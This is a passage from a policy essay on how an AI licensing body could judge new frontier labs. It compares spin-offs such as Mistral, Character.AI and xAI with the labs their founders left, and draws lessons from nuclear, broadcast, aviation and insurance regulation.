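Mistral founders Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it to the public within days. That September, Mistral went further than Meta and posted a link that let anybody download its first model. The company said at the time that the instruction-tuned version had no moderation mechanisms. The founders seem to have brought a preference for open release with them, much as spin-offs from pioneering disk-drive makers also tended to launch early.

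There is a reasonable safety argument for open release, since outside researchers can examine a downloaded model without the company's permission. But the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. The first Mistral model was too weak to make this very dangerous. Openly releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon would be much more dangerous, so a licensing body would need to know at what point the founders would stop releasing models openly.

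At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and that its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an early chatbot at Google and wanted to release it to the public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives refused, partly because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 to found Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and opened it to the public in September 2022. Shazeer later said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands.

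Character.AI's founders had argued at Google for releasing a chatbot to the public, and Google refused, so an examiner would have been wrong to credit their new company with Google's caution. They were like a product chief who leaves a lab because it tests for too long. Their position wasn't necessarily reckless, since Google's worries were partly about its reputation and ChatGPT's popularity soon showed that many people wanted a public chatbot. But an examiner could still have used the disagreement to decide which risk to look into first.

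In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November, more than three years after launch. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

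By then, Shazeer and De Freitas had returned to Google under a 2024 deal that also licensed Character.AI's technology to Google. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Character.AI, but its reviewers treated the lawsuits as a mark against Google DeepMind. So a spin-off's conduct lowered the standing of its founders' original lab, even though that lab had at first refused to release their chatbot.

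### How the labs score

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index makes it possible to compare three of these spin-offs with the labs their founders left. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. They sorted the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent a survey to all nine companies, and five completed it.

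Seven independent experts then graded the evidence, though not every expert graded every domain. They gave each company one letter grade per domain they covered and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The letters correspond to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

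A second measure comes from Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, who scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18 percent, and a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent.

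| Lab | Index score, winter 2025 | Index score, summer 2026 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | None published |

Anthropic scored highest on both measures, but its 2.66 is only a C+, and its framework scored barely higher than OpenAI's. Mistral ranked last of the nine companies in the index.

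xAI's score fell by 0.52 in about six months. The Institute had added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use, but they explain little of the fall. Future of Life Institute reviewers had already given xAI an F in that domain in 2025. An F covers averages below about 0.7, and each domain is a sixth of the total, so a further drop there could have lowered the overall score by at most 0.12.

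xAI's framework scored 31 percent for modelling how risks could lead to harm, the second-highest of the 12 companies, but 5 percent for describing how it would treat those risks, the lowest. This fits the idea that knowledge moves between labs more easily than routines and authority do. People from leading labs would know what a dangerous model might do, but xAI had not committed to doing much about it. The index reviewers also found that xAI had not defined who had authority to act when a model crossed a threshold.

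The two measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but had its own reviewers do the grading. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's framework as of May 2025, before the company weakened its pledge to pause.

### Whether a lab's origin predicts its score

If safety capability moved with founders, a spin-off should score about as well as its founders' previous labs. The next table lists a predicted score for each spin-off, calculated as the average of its main source labs' summer 2026 scores.

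| Spin-off | Source labs | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.66 | 0.38 |
| xAI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.34 |

The average error is 1.07. Ignoring the founders' origins and guessing 1.31, the average of the other six companies in the index, for every spin-off would have given a slightly smaller average error of 1.00. Three labs are far too few to show that origin is useless, but there is no sign in these three that it helps.

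The test also has to use the source labs' grades from 2026, because the index did not exist when most of these founders left. OpenAI in 2020 was a much smaller organisation than the one the reviewers graded, and it may have been more careful or less so. A better test would compare each spin-off with its source lab as it was when the founders worked there.

Aidan Gomez, another former Google Brain researcher, co-founded Cohere, whose framework scored 8 percent, the lowest of the 12. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later co-founded Inflection, which promised in Seoul to publish a framework but, like Mistral, hadn't done so when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Amodei, Shazeer and Gomez all worked at Google Brain, but their companies have very different safety records.

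Whether the founders had worked together may matter more. Anthropic's seven founders came from one lab, while xAI's came from at least five organisations, and research on stock analysts and law firms suggests that xAI would find it harder to rebuild a shared way of working. But Character.AI's founders had also worked closely together, and they carried over both their ability to build a chatbot and their wish to release it. Moving together may preserve a team's skills, but it doesn't make the team cautious.

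The founders' reasons for leaving predict somewhat more when they concern a particular decision. Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release a product that their employer considered unsafe, and they did so after leaving. Mistral's founders wanted open models and released them. General concern about AI was much less informative. Musk had expressed it for years, and Amodei's talk of vision and trust was nearly as vague, yet their labs' scores differ by about two points on a 4.3-point scale.

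A lab's first important choices seem to be even better evidence. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Mistral released a model without moderation, and Character.AI admitted users as young as 13. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as AsiaOne reported it, xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. Each lab made these choices within two years of its founding. A licensing body would have to decide before a lab made such choices, but it could ask for a detailed plan for the first release, including who may use the product and what would delay the release, and make the licence conditional on following the plan.

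This explanation benefits from hindsight. If Anthropic had ended up at the bottom of the index, people would probably remember that Amodei left because he believed in scaling, and might describe the 2022 delay as a slow start. The order of three labs is also very weak evidence. An examiner who picked one of the three graded spin-offs at random, and called its founders the most serious about safety, would have had a one in three chance of picking the lab that finished first. With 20 labs, that chance would be 5 percent.

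### How far to trust the grades

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and it generally has to assume that official reports are true. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered its survey.

The three companies stay in the same order, with large gaps between them, even without the information sharing domain, where disclosure counts most directly. On the standard grade-point scale, the remaining grades average 2.4 for Anthropic, 0.34 for xAI, and 0 for Mistral, which has five Fs. The other domains also reward disclosure, so leaving out this one doesn't fully remove the effect of disclosure. But outsiders can run safety benchmarks on Mistral's models and see the images that Grok produced, whatever the companies publish. Differences in disclosure are therefore unlikely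 to explain the whole gap between Anthropic and the other two.

The Institute concedes that its grades are less reliable on safety culture. The grades also can't be used to separate a founder's influence from that of later staff, investors or the law. Reviewers know which company they are grading, so a lab's reputation may affect its grades, which could make a famous safety-minded founder look more effective than the evidence warrants.

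The Institute also tends to grade only commercially successful spin-offs, because it chose companies largely by how well their models ranked in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in frontier AI. The index would therefore omit a lab that ran out of money because it delayed its models too long, or one that closed after a serious accident. The Institute reserves at least one place each for companies from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably helped Mistral get in. A comparable American start-up with equally weak safety practices might never have received a grade. The index also omits Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI leaders founded.

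## Examining parent companies, investors and partners

Founders leave their old lab's tools and routines behind, but a parent company can go on supplying its own for years. Its record could therefore be better evidence about a new lab than the founders' records are, as long as the parent really supplies something that makes the lab safer. An examiner can find out by asking these questions in order:

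1. Does the other company control the applicant, through shares, board seats or a contract?
2. Does it have a safety record in work that resembles frontier AI development?
3. Do its people and procedures operate inside the applicant now?
4. Does anything oblige it to keep supplying them?

Control comes first because a company that can overrule the applicant's safety staff matters even if it contributes nothing useful. The record comes before the people and procedures because a lab doesn't benefit from adopting a careless company's habits. But a good record shouldn't count in the applicant's favor if the applicant employs none of the people and uses none of the procedures behind it.

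### When a reactor changes hands

Nuclear regulators often deal with these questions. In the United States, nobody can take over a reactor's licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The new company must supply the same information about its technical and financial qualifications as it would for a first licence, and the NRC must find it qualified.

The Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts is a useful example because the new licensee had almost no record. Entergy shut the reactor down on 31 May 2019 and wanted to sell the plant to Holtec, which makes storage systems for used nuclear fuel. A Holtec subsidiary, Holtec Decommissioning International (HDI), would hold the operating licence and dismantle the plant. HDI did not become responsible for its first closed plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, until 1 July 2019.

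According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the applicants submitted organisation charts and the résumés of HDI's senior managers. They also said that HDI would draw on the experience of its parent and its main contractor. Some of that experience was indirect. In 2016 the consultancy Atkins bought the division of another company that was responsible for dismantling the Zion plant in Illinois. SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company that partly owned the contractor, bought Atkins in 2017. An examiner in such a case should ask how many of the people who worked at Zion would work at Pilgrim.

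The evidence from Pilgrim was stronger. Entergy's staff there would keep roughly the same jobs if they accepted offers from the contractor, one of the plant's senior managers would run the site for HDI, and HDI would adopt Entergy's approved procedures. The staff, written procedures and equipment would stay together under the new owner, so most of the routines could survive. Similarly, a company that buys a whole AI lab and keeps its staff should get more credit for the lab's record than one that hires five of its researchers.

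The NRC staff also asked whether HDI could handle two sites at once. HDI replied that each site would have its own leaders under one corporate team, with standard procedures for both. The staff approved the transfer in August 2019, while Pilgrim Watch, an antinuclear group, was still asking for a hearing. The commissioners who head the NRC could still have changed or rescinded the approval. They denied the hearing request in November 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC passes on Pilgrim Watch’s license petition* (2020). An AI licensing body should hesitate to approve first and hear objections later, because revoking a licence doesn't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

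The later record is mixed. In April 2019, before the transfer, the NRC had cited Holtec for changing the design of a fuel canister without the written evaluation that NRC rules required. In January 2022, HDI settled a case about security at Oyster Creek by agreeing to pay a penalty and take corrective measures. The NRC had concluded that the employee in charge of the guards' weapons deliberately skipped required inspections and falsified the records. Doell's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station License Termination Plan Readiness Assessment* records that NRC staff visited Pilgrim in March 2026 to discuss a draft plan for ending the licence.

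Neither violation caused a nuclear accident, and the two together don't prove that the NRC was wrong to approve HDI. But no one could have predicted the falsified inspections from an organisation chart or a résumé. It would also help to know whether that employee had worked at Oyster Creek under its previous owner, since a company that keeps a plant's staff also keeps their habits, good and bad.

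### What a licensee must be able to do itself

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how much a licensee can rely on others. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* requires every licensee to have a "core safety capability", meaning enough in-house knowledge, specialists and resources to keep control of safety at all times. A licensee may pay other companies to design or build things, but it must be an "intelligent customer" for their work. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to understand when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result.

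For example, a new AI lab might pay an outside firm to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An intelligent customer could say which dangers to test for, notice if the firm prompted the model badly, and reject the resulting report. If nobody at the lab could do this, the firm's expertise would protect the public only when the firm made no mistakes. Even an established lab can fail to be an intelligent customer, as Anthropic did with the partner that built its cybersecurity test environments.

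According to the ONR guidance, poor decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. But the guidance doesn't require the licensee to employ every expert directly. People seconded from a parent company can be part of the core capability, as can "embedded" contractors, who are trained by the licensee and follow its procedures. The inspector still has to consider whether the licensee has a reasonable balance between its own employees and everyone else.

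An AI examiner can use this to decide which of a parent's staff to count. The count would include a security engineer who works at the lab every day under the lab's rules, but not a team of 50 at the parent's headquarters that has promised to help if asked.

The company that designs a new reactor starts out with most of the expert knowledge about it. Before an applicant gets a licence, ONR expects it to have a plan for acquiring that knowledge and to have acquired enough to take control of the site. A company that has never run a reactor can therefore qualify. The licensees at Hinkley Point C in England and Barakah in the United Arab Emirates were both first-time operators with experienced backers. ONR's guidance on reactor design adds that a licensee that keeps relying on an outside designer must act as an intelligent customer for the design as well.

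ONR also expects "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its organisation as if it already had the licence, ideally for six to nine months. An AI lab could do the same with a model that is already public. It would take the model through its whole release process, including the meeting where someone may veto the release, while the examiner watched. This would show whether procedures borrowed from a parent company work when the new lab's staff use them.

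The parent can set strategy and monitor performance, but ONR says the licensee must be able to shut down "without recourse to the parent company". The parent's representatives shouldn't dominate the licensee's board, and the parent shouldn't take away skilled people the licensee needs for safety unless the two have agreed on an alternative.

These limits conflict with crediting a new lab with its parent's record. The more the parent's people run the lab, the better that record describes it, but the harder it becomes for the lab to defy the parent. ONR lets the parent lend people as long as the licensee keeps the authority. For an AI lab, that would mean a seconded head of testing could stop a release that the parent wanted, then return to the parent without losing rank or pay. An examiner should check the secondment agreement for these protections, because someone whose next promotion depends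 on the parent may be reluctant to stop the release.

### When a parent's misconduct counts

A parent company's record can also count against an applicant. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, has to decide whether an owner's misconduct elsewhere makes a station unfit for a licence.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) handled an early case involving a parent company's misconduct badly. It refused to renew RKO General's television licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. RKO was a subsidiary of General Tire, which had admitted "a staggering variety of corporate misconduct", as the court noted in *Rko General Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. In 1981 the court rejected most of the FCC's reasons. It upheld only the Boston refusal, because RKO itself had withheld evidence from the FCC during the case, and not directly because of General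 Tire's misconduct.

The FCC adopted a narrower character policy in 1986. The FCC's *Application for Renewal of License* (2007) quotes the policy's aim, which is to look at traits that predict whether an applicant will be honest with the FCC and follow its rules. A parent's misconduct matters if the parent and the station have a close, continuing relationship and share senior people who are active in running the station. Fraud by a parent's chief executive who also runs the station counts, but price-fixing by managers in the parent's tyre division who have nothing to do with the station normally doesn't. The FCC revised the policy between 1990 and 1992, and FindLaw's *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants* shows that federal regulations still referred to it in January 2025.

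An AI licensing body could use this test with little change. It fits the research on financial advisers, which found that misconduct tends to recur among the same individuals. It would also prevent a large company's unrelated offences from disqualifying every lab it owns.

Another part of the policy would work badly for AI. The FCC generally ignores allegations about conduct outside broadcasting unless a court or another agency has ruled on them. In January 2025, it renewed the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station despite a petition based on Fox News's false statements about the voting-machine maker Dominion. According to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025), the FCC found no evidence that the station had aired the statements and no final court decision that reflected on its owner's character. The FCC added, in a passage quoted by The Desk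 (2025), that the state court hadn't found at summary judgment that the parent company, Fox Corporation, published them. Fox had settled with Dominion for $787.5 million in 2023, before the trial could resolve the remaining issues.

The FCC had treated settlements similarly in its 2007 decision. TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster with business ties to a Californian station, had paid $8.5 million to settle securities charges that included civil fraud. The FCC didn't count the charges, because a consent decree isn't a ruling. Under this approach, a rich parent company can keep adverse rulings off its record by settling every case.

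The FCC's defence is that it lacks the expertise to judge conduct unrelated to broadcasting. That is reasonable for securities law, but an AI licensing body should have the expertise to judge whether a parent hid a dangerous test result. Such cases may never reach a court, so a body that waited for a verdict would rarely count this conduct against a parent. The licensing body should make its own findings from documents and give the parent a chance to reply.

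### What new owners did to reactor safety

These rules assume that ownership affects safety, but there is little direct evidence of how. The best-known study is Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). Around 2000, utilities with government-regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the buyers would cut corners on safety.

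Hausman compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period. If incidents had fallen by 30 percent at sold reactors and 20 percent elsewhere, Hausman would have attributed only the extra 10 points to the sale, because something else must have caused the shared improvement. In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) reports reductions in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is still notable because other researchers found that the sold reactors also generated substantially more electricity.

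Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they regarded as errors of method and data, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms. On a cautious reading, the sales probably didn't make reactors less safe on these measures and may have made them safer, but nobody could measure the change in the risk of a catastrophe.

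The study can't show that the buyers brought better safety routines, because the reactors also lost their price regulation. Hausman suggests that financial incentives explain the result. A reactor that sells electricity at market prices loses large profits whenever it is shut down, and the NRC can shut down an unsafe reactor, so the owner gains by preventing incidents.

An AI lab's owner usually faces the opposite incentive, since delaying a model costs money immediately while an incident may not interrupt sales. A licensing body could change this by making it likely that an unsafe lab would have to stop work. Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant nearing permanent closure might skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect. An examiner should be similarly wary of a lab whose parent is considering closing it.

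### xAI under SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI is no longer a start-up that depends on outside investors. Musk runs both companies.

SpaceX also has a serious safety record, though in rocketry. It has flown astronauts for NASA since 2020, after years of reviews, but in 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in fines for alleged breaches of SpaceX's launch licences. Some of its skills could help an AI lab. Launch teams rehearse stopping a countdown at the last moment and investigate failures in detail, and few AI labs are known for doing either. But SpaceX also develops rockets by flying prototypes until they fail, usually over areas that officials have cleared of people. This habit would be dangerous at xAI, which can't keep people away from the failures of a chatbot with millions of users.

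There is little public evidence that SpaceX's launch safety staff or procedures have any role in releasing xAI's models. The complaint that xAI had released Grok 4.5 without a required safety report came five months after SpaceX bought the company. An examiner could ask SpaceX who can call off a launch, then ask xAI who can call off a model release. If xAI names someone who has done so and who learned the job in launch control, it would deserve some credit. If it can name only Musk, the purchase has added nothing, because he already had that power.

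Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting support either. SpaceX could move engineers or computing power from xAI to another project at any time, unless a licence condition prevented this.

The FCC's test would be easy to meet because the companies are closely related and share a leader who is active in both. Any dishonesty by that leader towards rocket regulators should therefore count when a licensing body assesses xAI. This means xAI could lose credit because of SpaceX's record but couldn't yet gain any. That is fairer than it sounds, because a leader's attitude to regulators can carry over to another company in a day, while a launch team's discipline takes years to rebuild.

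### A flight under another airline's name

A company can also lend its reputation to a newcomer it doesn't control. On 12 February 2009, Continental Connection flight 3407 from Newark crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Passengers had bought tickets under Continental's name, but the operator was Colgan Air, a regional airline owned by a different company, Pinnacle Airlines. Colgan hired and trained the pilots and wrote their procedures.

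The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the plane had slowed too much as it approached the airport. The control column shook to warn the crew that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain should have pushed the column forward to gain speed, but he pulled it back, and the plane stalled. The Board also blamed the crew for failing to monitor their speed and for chatting when they should have been concentrating. It criticised Colgan's procedures for choosing and managing airspeed in icy conditions. The captain had failed several flight tests, and he hadn't told Colgan about all his earlier failures when he applied.

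Continental had decades of experience, but the Colgan crew flying the plane shared very little of it. Someone who chose the flight because they trusted Continental was unknowingly crediting Colgan with Continental's record.

Congress responded with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. It led to stricter limits on pilots' working hours, better training in recovering from stalls, and a database that lets airlines see a pilot's record at earlier employers. Ticket sellers must now tell customers before they buy which airline will operate each flight. The best-known reform raised the usual minimum for new co-pilots from 250 flying hours to 1,500, though both pilots on flight 3407 already had more than 1,500. The database and the training address the causes of this crash much more directly.

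The operating airline remained responsible for the safety of its own flights, which seems right, because only the operator can watch its crews every day. A similar problem could arise if a large cloud company sold a new lab's model under its own brand, because customers would probably assume that the cloud company had tested it. The examiner should find out which company ran each test, and give the lab credit for the cloud company's testing only if the cloud company tested this model and could have refused to sell it.

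### The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was closer than most. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without acquiring control, and the companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most powerful models before release. On paper, an examiner would hope to find this arrangement, because it gives an experienced partner a formal role in the newer company's decisions.

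The joint board's approval process didn't always work as described. The *New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's prior approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

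The partner with the longer record skipped the review in the first case, so an examiner can't assume that the established company will be the careful one. The board may have worked well on other occasions, but little of its work is public. An examiner with access to its files could start by listing the date the board approved each model and the date anyone outside the two companies first used it. For the Indian test, the date of first use would come before the date of approval.

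### What Nvidia could give Safe Superintelligence

Most investors have much less to do with a lab's safety than Microsoft had with OpenAI's. In July 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which still had no product or revenue. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that neither company disclosed the sum. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth multiple billions of dollars.

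Nvidia gives SSI money and chips, and its engineers could probably help SSI run a large cluster reliably. They might also help protect a model from theft, because some of Nvidia's chips can keep data encrypted during processing. None of this gives SSI a routine for deciding whether a model is safe. Nvidia has published its own framework for assessing the risks of AI models, but there is no public sign that SSI uses it or that Nvidia can delay an SSI release.

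SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia invested in SSI after getting rare access to its secret research, and that Nvidia said the lab had reached significant milestones. Nvidia's approval may be good evidence that the research is promising, but it is weak evidence about safety unless Nvidia also looked at the lab's tests and security, because investors mostly want to know whether a lab will succeed. Alphabet has also invested in SSI, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind has tested frontier models for years, but a shareholding doesn't by itself give SSI that experience.

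The investment could even make SSI harder to license. With ten times the computing power, a lab can train a much more capable model, but its safety team may stay the same size. After a large investment, an examiner should therefore reassess whether the lab can handle what it is about to build.

A licensing body would also need to decide when an investor is important enough to examine. In a similar situation, the FCC takes account of a financial interest worth more than 33 percent of a media company's total assets if the holder is also a major supplier of its programmes. TV Azteca had lent $129 million to the owner of the Californian station, supplied the station's programmes, and held an option to buy the station for $250 million. The loan was 52 percent of the option price, but the FCC said this price wasn't necessarily the value of the assets. The FCC never decided whether its character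 policy covered TV Azteca, because it found no misconduct that would have mattered.

A version for AI could cover investors that also supply most of a lab's chips, since such a supplier can put pressure on the lab even with few votes. The rule would have to define the total used to calculate an investor's share. If a lab had $7 billion in assets and a chip supplier invested another $4 billion, the supplier's share would be 36 percent of $11 billion, and the rule would apply. If the licensing body used a market valuation of $36 billion after the investment, the share would be only 11 percent. Assets are the better measure, because a high valuation reflects hopes for the future and shouldn't make a supplier's influence look smaller.

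### What an investor can require by contract

An investor can reasonably argue that it can make a lab safer without controlling it. It can refuse to pay unless the lab accepts safeguards, and a new lab that needs billions of dollars may accept terms that no regulator could impose. A chip supplier that delivers in batches is in an especially strong position because it can withhold the next batch.

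This is a good argument for giving credit to a real safeguard, but investors often have reason not to enforce one. Suppose an investor with a $3 billion stake has the right to delay a release for more tests. The delay would reduce the value of the stake by $150 million and cut the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company from 2 percent to 1 percent. The investor would avoid an expected loss of only $30 million (1 percent of $3 billion), so it would lose money by insisting on the delay. But if the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage to the public, the delay would prevent an expected $1 billion of that damage. Hausman makes the same point about nuclear plants, whose owners bear only part of the cost of a disaster because the law limits their liability.

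The examiner therefore needs proof that the safeguard exists and that somebody has used it.

| What the investor says it provides | Weak proof | Strong proof |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | A promise of "responsible development" | The contract names the tests, the limits and an independent tester, and the lab has delivered dated reports |
| Security | A questionnaire that the lab filled in | The investor's specialists tried to steal a dummy model, and the lab fixed the weaknesses they found |
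| Power to stop | A seat on the board | The investor can withhold the next batch of chips after a failed test, and both companies have rehearsed this |
| Lasting support | An announcement of a long-term partnership | The contract has a minimum term and still applies if the investor sells its stake |

Even a contract that offers strong proof can be changed at any time if both companies agree. If an investor and a lab both want an early launch, nobody else can normally make them run the tests they had agreed to. A licensing body could solve this by copying the important terms into the licence. The companies would then need its permission to drop a test, and the lab would have to report within days if the investor stopped providing something that had earned the lab credit.

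## Setting a weight for the inherited record

Once the examiner has checked the founders and owners, someone has to decide how much weight to give their records. American insurers face a similar problem when a business changes owners or reopens under a new name, and they solve it with published rules and arithmetic.

### Accident records that follow a business

Workers' compensation insurance pays for injuries at work. The insurer multiplies an employer's standard premium by a figure based on its past claims, so 1.26 adds 26% and 0.86 takes off 14%. An employer gets 1.00 until it has enough history.

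When someone buys a whole business, its record normally goes to the buyer. In an example from New York's rating board, NYCIRB, a company rated 1.26 buys one rated 0.86, and their combined rating is 1.14. If the owner sells only part of a business, the record for that part moves to the buyer and no longer counts for the seller. If the insurer can't separate that part's figures from the rest, the seller keeps the whole record, and a buyer with no rating of its own gets 1.00.

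The board will drop an old record only if it confirms that the ownership is new or largely new, the business has moved into a different insurance class, and its processes and hazards have changed. A roofing firm sold to entirely new owners therefore keeps its record of falls as long as it continues roofing.

By this logic, a company that bought an entire AI lab and carried on its work would inherit the lab's record, good or bad. Five researchers who left the lab to start their own company would inherit nothing and begin at 1.00, because no business changed hands. *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance* (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024) includes an exception for Texas. The state's insurance department can require a new rating if there is proof that a change in management or operations will probably reduce losses, so better management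 can improve a company's rating.

Employers have 90 days to report a change of ownership. The Texas manual prohibits any action that produces a wrong rating, whatever the employer intended and even if the action has a legitimate business reason. This approach is sensible for AI too, because a licensing body could correct a lab's inherited credit without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

Unemployment insurance had a worse problem with evasion. States charge employers a higher tax if more of their former workers claim benefits. Some employers escaped a high rate by forming a new company with a lower rate and moving staff into it (Alabama Department of Workforce, *President Signs Legislation Aiming to Stop SUTA-Dumping*, 2004). (SUTA stands for state unemployment tax acts.) Congress responded with the *SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004*. *Unemployment Insurance Laws, 2004* (Lancaster,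 2005) describes the act as a nationwide minimum standard. States must now transfer the claims record whenever a business moves between two employers under "substantially common ownership, management, or control".

Under the Act, a business's record also doesn't transfer if the buyer isn't yet an employer and acquires the business mainly to get its low tax rate. States must penalise anyone who knowingly breaks these rules or knowingly advises someone else to, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance.

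Common management can be enough to connect two companies. Under Montana's rule on *Experience-Rating Record Transfer*, two companies have common management if the same person is a corporate officer of both, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. An AI licensing body could use a similar test to catch labs that reopen under a new name, as chameleon carriers do in trucking. It should also copy the ban on buying a good record. Otherwise, a careless company could gain a careful lab's record by buying the lab after its staff had left.

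These rules only set a price, though. An insurer can correct a wrong rating later, so it can give credit more readily than a body that licenses AI labs.

### How insurers weigh a short record

Ratings like these depend on how much an insurer should trust a short record. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, when the average driver has 0.2. The driver is probably worse than average but may also have been unlucky, so the best forecast is somewhere between the two figures:

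estimate = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

Z is the credibility of the driver's own record. In the most useful version of the theory, Z = n/(n + K), where n is the number of observations, here years, and K is the number of years at which the driver's own record gets half the weight. If K were 5, Z would be 5/10 and the forecast would be 0.4 accidents a year. If K were 20, Z would be 5/25 and the forecast would be 0.28.

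Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines K as the average year-to-year variance in one driver's results, divided by the variance in true accident rates across drivers. K is large when accidents are mostly luck, in which case the insurer should rely on the average, and small when drivers differ greatly in skill, in which case a few years of data are very informative. Actuaries normally estimate K from data but sometimes choose it by judgment.

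A new AI lab has no releases of its own, so n = 0 and Z = 0, and the estimate depends entirely on other labs' records. The examiner could use the average record of new labs, the source lab's record, or a mixture of the two.

### Counting another lab's record at a discount

Medical statisticians often need such a mixture when they run a small trial of a treatment already tested in a larger one. They want to use the earlier results without treating the two trials as identical. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) proposed the power prior, which weights the earlier data by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 ignores the earlier trial, and a factor of 1 counts each of its patients as much as a patient in the new one. At a factor of 0.1, 40 old patients count as four new ones.

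The choice of weight can determine the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders, using an earlier trial of 823 other patients as the historical data. When they gave the earlier trial a weight of about 26%, the 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero, so the drug might have done nothing. At about 53%, the interval excluded zero and the drug appeared to work. They advise analysts to try several weights, both small and large.

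### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a licensing body requires a safety test before every release, and the examiner wants to estimate how often the applicant will skip it.

The examiner first needs a starting assumption about how often a lab skips the test when nothing is known about it. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its two parameters work like counts of skipped and completed tests, and the expected skip rate is the first divided by their sum. The examiner chooses Beta(2,2), which gives an expected rate of 50%, as if the lab had already skipped the test in two of four observed releases. This assumption is harsh, and a licensing body with data on earlier newcomers should use those data instead.

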